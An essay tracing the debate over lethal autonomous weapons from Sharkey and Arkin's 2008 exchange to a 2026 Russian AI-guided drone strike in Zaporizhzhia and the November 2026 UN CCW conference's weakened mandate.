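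Despite all this, Sharkey did not want Arkin to stop. He wrote that the real value of the work would be to add safety constraints to armed robots to reduce civilian casualties. Talk of humane robots, he wrote, only created false expectations. Someone who wants the weapons banned can still accept the governor as an extra safety device on a weapon whose targets a person chooses.

### Anderson and Waxman against a ban

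Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, the law professors whose view of war crimes trials Sharkey rejected, opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because the machines might turn out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. In that case, a ban would lead to the deaths of people it was supposed to protect. They also expected armies to automate one function after another, which would leave no obvious moment for a ban to take effect, and they doubted that a treaty would restrain the governments most likely to misuse the weapons. They preferred to apply the existing laws of war to each new weapon and let governments develop common standards along the way.

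This approach relies heavily on legal reviews of weapons, but Sharkey gives a good example of how a combination of approved parts can go unreviewed. US reviewers ask whether a weapon causes needless suffering, whether someone can control it and direct it at a lawful target, and whether any treaty or domestic law prohibits it. When the US put Hellfire missiles on the Predator, its military lawyers decided that the combination needed no review because they had already approved the aircraft and the missile separately. An army could likewise put an approved gun on an approved autonomous robot without a new review.

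A government could fix that by requiring a new review whenever someone arms a robot, so the example supports stricter reviews more than a ban. The argument about saving lives is harder to answer, but it depends on machines learning to tell civilians from combatants at least as well as soldiers do. If they never do, banning their use among civilians won't lead to more civilian deaths.

### From cows to combatants

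In 2008 neither man could prove his forecast. Sharkey told New Scientist that robots did not have the power to discriminate and added, "I don't know if they ever will." Arkin conceded that the state of the art was poor but expected robots to eventually outperform people in the fog of war. Sharkey cited the state of computer vision as evidence. Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots* reported in 2008 that, after decades of research, computers could not even pick a cow out of a barnyard scene.

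Machines' failure to recognise objects was a temporary engineering limit, and engineers have largely overcome it. Free software can routinely find a cow in a photograph, and armies use the same kind of software in weapons. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) reported in January that both autonomous and semi-autonomous drones were in use at the front in Ukraine, and that some could complete an attack without a person at the final stage. Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), explained that developers train such systems on thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person".

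Judging a person's legal status is different from recognizing a cow, which is a cow whatever it is doing. Whether a man with a rifle is a lawful target often depends on things no camera can see. Better vision will pick up more of the signs, but training on pictures can't supply an answer that the picture doesn't contain.

This limit may well last, but it applies to people too, since a drone pilot looking at the same picture would not know the man's status. People on the spot can find out more by asking a neighbour, shouting a warning or waiting to see what the man does. A robot can also wait, and today's AI systems can hold a conversation, so the comparison with soldiers is closer than it was in 2008.

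### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone that looks like a model aeroplane. According to the Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic team Kramer cites, the operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. The forensic team had examined the wreckage.

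The drone never reached them. It failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) named the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

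The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, so no pilot could have been steering them by radio. This alone does not show that they chose targets, because older drones that fly to fixed coordinates do not need a pilot either. The computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin module that costs a few hundred dollars, provided better evidence. The Russians had not encrypted it, and Ukrainian officials said they could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and code showing which types of target, such as propane tanks, it had been trained to recognise and attack.

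Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, and said it does not sell them in Russia, though resellers do. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) pointed out that the photographed modules came from two other drones, and that the report does not show the remains of the one that caused the deaths. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

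Robert Sparrow was not convinced that the drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he pointed out that people had decided to attack gas cylinders, chosen the service station and launched the drone towards it, which left little for the machine to select. He compared it to the Harpy and an American anti-ship missile that picks the most valuable ship in a group. In his view, the case was new because Russia had used such a drone, its chip was widely available and civilians had reportedly died.

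As Sparrow says, the drone decided very little, but it still fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Arkin had defined lethal autonomy in a UN publication as the ability to attack without a human initiating or confirming the choice of target or the attack. He added that a person would always give the robot its mission. The Russians gave this drone a mission and left the final choice of target to its software. The BLU-108 is autonomous in the same limited sense.

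The strike is weak evidence that machines cannot discriminate. There is no indication in the reports that the software mistook a person for a propane tank. The drone hit a building on the way, which a remotely controlled drone might also have done. The worse failure was the operators' decision to target propane tanks, which the software had learned to recognise. A propane tank at a petrol station is normally a civilian object, so the drone would have been attacking one even if it had worked perfectly.

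This is also a problem for Canning's recommendation to target things and not people. The drone was aiming at a thing, though not a weapon, and three people died. Canning had foreseen part of the danger. Sharkey quoted his 2005 warning that other countries would develop the technology without the same "moral structure" or safeguards. An ethical governor might have stopped the drone from approaching people, but only if the Russians had wanted to install one.

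The people who chose a petrol station as the target and launched an experimental weapon at it in a city are responsible for the deaths, whether or not they meant to kill anyone, so the strike did not create a responsibility gap. The drone did not make the kind of choice that would shift responsibility away from them. Identifying them is difficult in practice, and Sharkey's long chain of candidates is even longer here because it includes the resellers who supplied the chip.

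### A trial to settle the disagreement

We would have to test machines and soldiers on the same cases to find out whether machines can discriminate as well as soldiers. Actors could play fighters and civilians in a mock town. Lawyers who know the full facts would decide each person's status beforehand. The machine and a group of experienced soldiers would see the same sensor images, have the same time to decide and use simulated weapons. Critics should write the cases and keep them secret from the developers. The cases could include Sharkey's examples of insurgents at a burial and children with empty rifles, as well as a lookout on the phone and a man surrendering with a dirty handkerchief.

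The organisers would have to count missed fighters as well as wrongful attacks, because a machine that never fires will never shoot a civilian. To be fair, they should compare the rates of wrongful attack when the machine and the soldiers hit the same share of real fighters. The trial would also have to be large, because a machine that makes no wrongful attacks in *n* independent cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it goes wrong less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake. The actors should then study the machine and try to fool it, as a real enemy would.

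If the machine still did as well as the soldiers, Sharkey's objection about discrimination would fail, at least for the conditions tested. A poor result would be less conclusive, since Arkin could reasonably ask for more time. But if successive machines became excellent at spotting rifles and made no progress in recognising burials and surrenders, Sharkey would have good grounds for calling the limit lasting. Proportionality would need a separate test, because lawyers cannot write down the right answers in advance. The organisers could check only whether the machine agrees with experienced commanders as often as the commanders agree with one another.

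## From the article to ICRAC, Stop Killer Robots and the United Nations

Less than seven years after the column, governments met at the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons. Sharkey helped bring that about, as several people involved have written. The column itself seems to have played only a small part.

### A lecture, a committee and a campaign

In February 2008 Sharkey took his argument to people who plan for wars, in a keynote address at the Royal United Services Institute. He said that the world was taking its first steps towards an international robot arms race. Times Higher Education reported that he also warned that robots could become standard terrorist weapons, because prices were falling and amateurs could buy ready-made parts. Software that was better at telling civilians from soldiers would do little to reduce this danger, because a terrorist may not care about the difference.

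In September 2009 Sharkey met the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow in Sheffield, with one of the four joining electronically. They had read one another's papers and found they had the same worries. The four founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that autonomous weapons had been in US military roadmaps since the early 2000s, but governments had held no international discussion about them.

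In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders asked governments to start discussing arms control for robots. They proposed discussing bans on armed autonomous systems, robots with nuclear weapons and robot weapons in space, as well as limits on the range and weapons of remote-controlled systems. This went well beyond the earlier position of Sharkey, who had no special complaint about remote control. The founders worried that any armed robot could make it easier to start a war.

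ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin a year later, where a majority voted for a longer statement and 21 people signed it. The signatories held that at least one human being must be personally responsible for every decision to use force. They accepted that a treaty might need exceptions where automation was long established or protected people from immediate threats, which would presumably cover a warship's defences against missiles. Other participants disagreed with the wording, the ethics or the political strategy. The Register (2010) wrote scornfully that "nobody serious has paid Sharkey and his robofear concerns any attention".

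Richard Moyes, who had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, took up the subject with other campaigners. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC, and in October the two groups met Moyes's organisation Article 36, the Nobel Women's Initiative, Pugwash and a Dutch peace group in New York. They agreed to campaign for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. They launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from the UK Parliament on 23 April 2013. The campaign's demand was narrower than ICRAC's because it did not cover remote-controlled drones.

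### Sharkey's influence

The best evidence of what Sharkey contributed is *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a case study the University of Sheffield submitted to a national research assessment. The university had good reason to emphasize its professor's influence, but it quoted letters from people who were in a position to know what he had done.

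The director of Human Rights Watch's arms division wrote that Sharkey's work had been "hugely influential" in *Losing Humanity*, its November 2012 report, which cites him on 17 pages. The director also called him a key driver in creating the campaign. Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that Sharkey had influenced his own 2010 report and the 2013 report by his successor, Christof Heyns. In the 2013 report, Heyns asked governments to stop testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules.

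The documented path from Sharkey's work to a UN report and an international campaign does not start with the column. University of Sheffield staff dated his press campaign from the Guardian piece of August 2007, and thought that a July 2008 article, "Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom", had established him as the leading expert urging caution. They mentioned *Computer* only in a list of journals that had published him.

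Some apparent results of the campaigning are probably coincidences. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons three days after *Losing Humanity* came out, which was too soon for the report to have prompted it, although the wider debate may have. It is also hard to say what would have happened without Sharkey. Campaigners who had already won two weapons treaties might well have found the issue by themselves, though perhaps later and without a roboticist to speak for them.

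### How computing professionals answered

ICRAC turned the column's appeal to the profession into a petition. Frank Sauer, a political scientist who had signed the Berlin statement, posted it online. *The Scientists’ Call* (Sauer, 2012) addresses the petition to computer scientists, engineers and roboticists, and by October 2013, 272 of them from 37 countries had signed. *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (Sharkey, 2013) repeated the petition's central sentence for the press: "decisions about the application of violent force must not be delegated to machines".

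That was a tiny part of the profession, but the next appeal drew much more support. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) reported that more than 3,000 AI researchers and related professionals had signed an open letter, released at a conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, hosted the letter. According to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, the signatories included current and former presidents of professional societies and senior people at Google DeepMind, Facebook and IBM. They mainly feared an arms race in weapons that would be cheap to mass-produce. Sharkey had told the Royal United Services Institute something similar, but the similarity does not show that the signatories got the idea from him.

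A backer of the letter argued in The Conversation that a ban would stigmatize the weapons enough to keep regular armed forces from using them. Terrorists would ignore the ban, the backer wrote, but they would have to develop the technology themselves because nobody would be selling it. The second point is much less convincing now, because the computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia is an ordinary commercial product, and a ban on weapons would not take it off the market.

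A researcher risks very little by signing a letter. Google employees risked more in 2018, when they protested against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter telling their chief executive that Google should not be in the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. ICRAC published a letter of support from academics. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, since people still decided whom to attack. The staff objected to helping with the killing at all, and many also feared what the work would lead to.

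In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement in February that today's AI was not reliable enough to run such weapons, although he thought they might one day prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company went to court. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits.

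Amodei's reason is very close to the one Sharkey gave in 2007. Both men said that the machines were not good enough for the job. Unlike the Google staff's objection, theirs would no longer apply if machines became good enough.

*No Evil Robots*, a robotics researcher's web page, makes the simplest case for refusing such work. It argues that researchers can choose whether to build autonomous killer robots, and that if nobody builds them, they can never threaten anyone. This works only if everyone refuses, and one researcher who refuses usually just leaves the job to another, who may be less careful. If amateurs can build crude robot weapons, as Sharkey warns, the profession cannot prevent such weapons by withholding its labour. Refusal has more effect where the skills are scarce. Only a few companies can build the most capable AI models, and the Pentagon would hardly have fought Anthropic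 over something it could easily get elsewhere.

Those who think computer scientists should work on autonomous weapons have two main arguments. Arkin argues that good engineering could save civilians whom frightened or angry soldiers would kill. The other argument is that a country attacked with autonomous drones may need its own, especially when jamming cuts the radio link to remote-controlled ones, and that engineers who refuse to help leave their fellow citizens less protected. This argument is strong for a country in Ukraine's position, but it does not justify every project. An engineer who accepts it could still refuse to work on a weapon that roams through cities looking for people. Sharkey also judged projects individually, and he wanted Arkin to continue adding safety constraints to armed robots.

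### What governments want

Most governments that want new law favour a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a version of this in 2021. It would ban weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and weapons designed to attack people. It would limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of use for all other autonomous weapons. The limit on area would have a similar effect to the short reach of the BLU-108's warheads, and the ban on attacking people resembles Canning's rule that machines should target things. Zaporizhzhia illustrates why a rule about targets also needs a rule about places.

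Support for new law has grown a great deal. Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, reported that only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban at the first UN meeting on the subject. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states ready to negotiate from a draft that a UN expert group had been revising since 2024. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The two later figures are not directly comparable with the earlier five, because a state can be willing to negotiate without wanting a complete ban.

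These states argue that autonomous weapons raise entirely new problems, which laws written for human fighters do not settle. Many of these states are also more likely to face such weapons than to build them, but this cannot be the only reason for their position, because France, Germany and Italy, which all have large arms industries, joined a call for negotiations in October 2026.

A second option is guidance that is not legally binding. In 2023 the US launched a declaration of this kind, and more than 50 states endorsed it, promising measures such as legal reviews and proper training. Governments can agree on guidance quickly and revise it as the technology changes, and military powers are more willing to accept it. But governments can also ignore it without breaking the law. Sharkey expected a country that was losing a war to use whatever it had, so a voluntary promise would be least reliable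 then.

The third option is to rely on existing law. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, the US largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with the laws of war. Britain has also argued that existing law is enough. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that Russia and Israel oppose binding rules too. Schmitt defended this position on the ground that the law already forbids using any weapon indiscriminately. A less respectable motive is that countries with the technology want a free hand to develop it, and a government can hold the position for both reasons. The practical weakness of this approach is that every state reviews its own weapons, and the US decision not to review the Predator's missiles shows how lightly a state can do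 that.

### The conference of November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members can add protocols on particular weapons. They began in May 2014, when representatives of 87 countries met in Geneva for four days. Sharkey and Arkin debated there whether machines could comply with the laws of war. Sharkey announced that the first part of ICRAC's mission was complete, since governments had started the discussion it had asked for. ICRAC has kept attending. Sharkey delivered its statement on human control of weapons in April 2018 (ICRAC, *Noel Sharkey*), and Asaro spoke on ethics for ICRAC at informal talks of the UN General Assembly in May 2025 (ICRAC 2025).

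CCW members decide everything by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. Members did agree in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons, before any army had used them widely. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas the US, Russia and Israel expect to fight partly with autonomous weapons.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for action, and the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the last good chance to meet it. The 50 states behind the October call wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for this one-year timetable. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a less ambitious proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign's count halfway through, in Stop Killer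 Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, was close to Reuters' figure of about 100.

Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, gives the fullest account of what happened next in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes that Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text they have not agreed on. Some wanted the words "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". Others wanted the new text mainly to clarify existing law, with new rules only where necessary.

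The talks were due to end at six on Friday evening but continued through the night, as the majority gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the US. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", and by about two in the morning it was an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three both phrases were gone, and just before five the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

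The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". Løvold blames both Russia and the US, but the objections he reports from the last night came from Russia. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported that campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. The US had long opposed binding rules and, by Løvold's account, helped to weaken the text. It is unclear whether the US would have blocked a mandate to negotiate if Russia had given way.

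The new mandate is a small step forward from the 2023 one, under which the expert group could only "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. Governments have now agreed to produce the instrument itself, but not to make it binding. Thöni expects it to set out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states may use under regulation. Russia or the US can still block a binding text in 2028, and neither has given any sign of changing its mind.

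States that want a treaty could instead pursue one in the General Assembly, which decides by vote. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows that they can assemble a large majority there, at least for a resolution that creates no legal duties. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. But Russia and the US would probably stay out, so the treaty would not bind the countries whose weapons worry its supporters most. It could still stigmatize the weapons and make it harder for companies in member states to supply parts. That seems worth having if the CCW produces nothing binding by 2028, though it would be much less than a ban that the main military powers obeyed.

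The international discussion that Sharkey called for in winter 2008 has lasted more than twelve years, but the legislation he wanted on how armies could use the robots still does not exist. If the majority in Geneva had prevailed, he could have got a treaty that banned some weapons and regulated others, which is closer to his early request than to the total ban he was demanding by 2012. He also predicted that armies would deploy the robots piecemeal and with little warning, which is more or less what happened. The delegates who meet over the next two years will be trying to write rules for weapons that are already in use.
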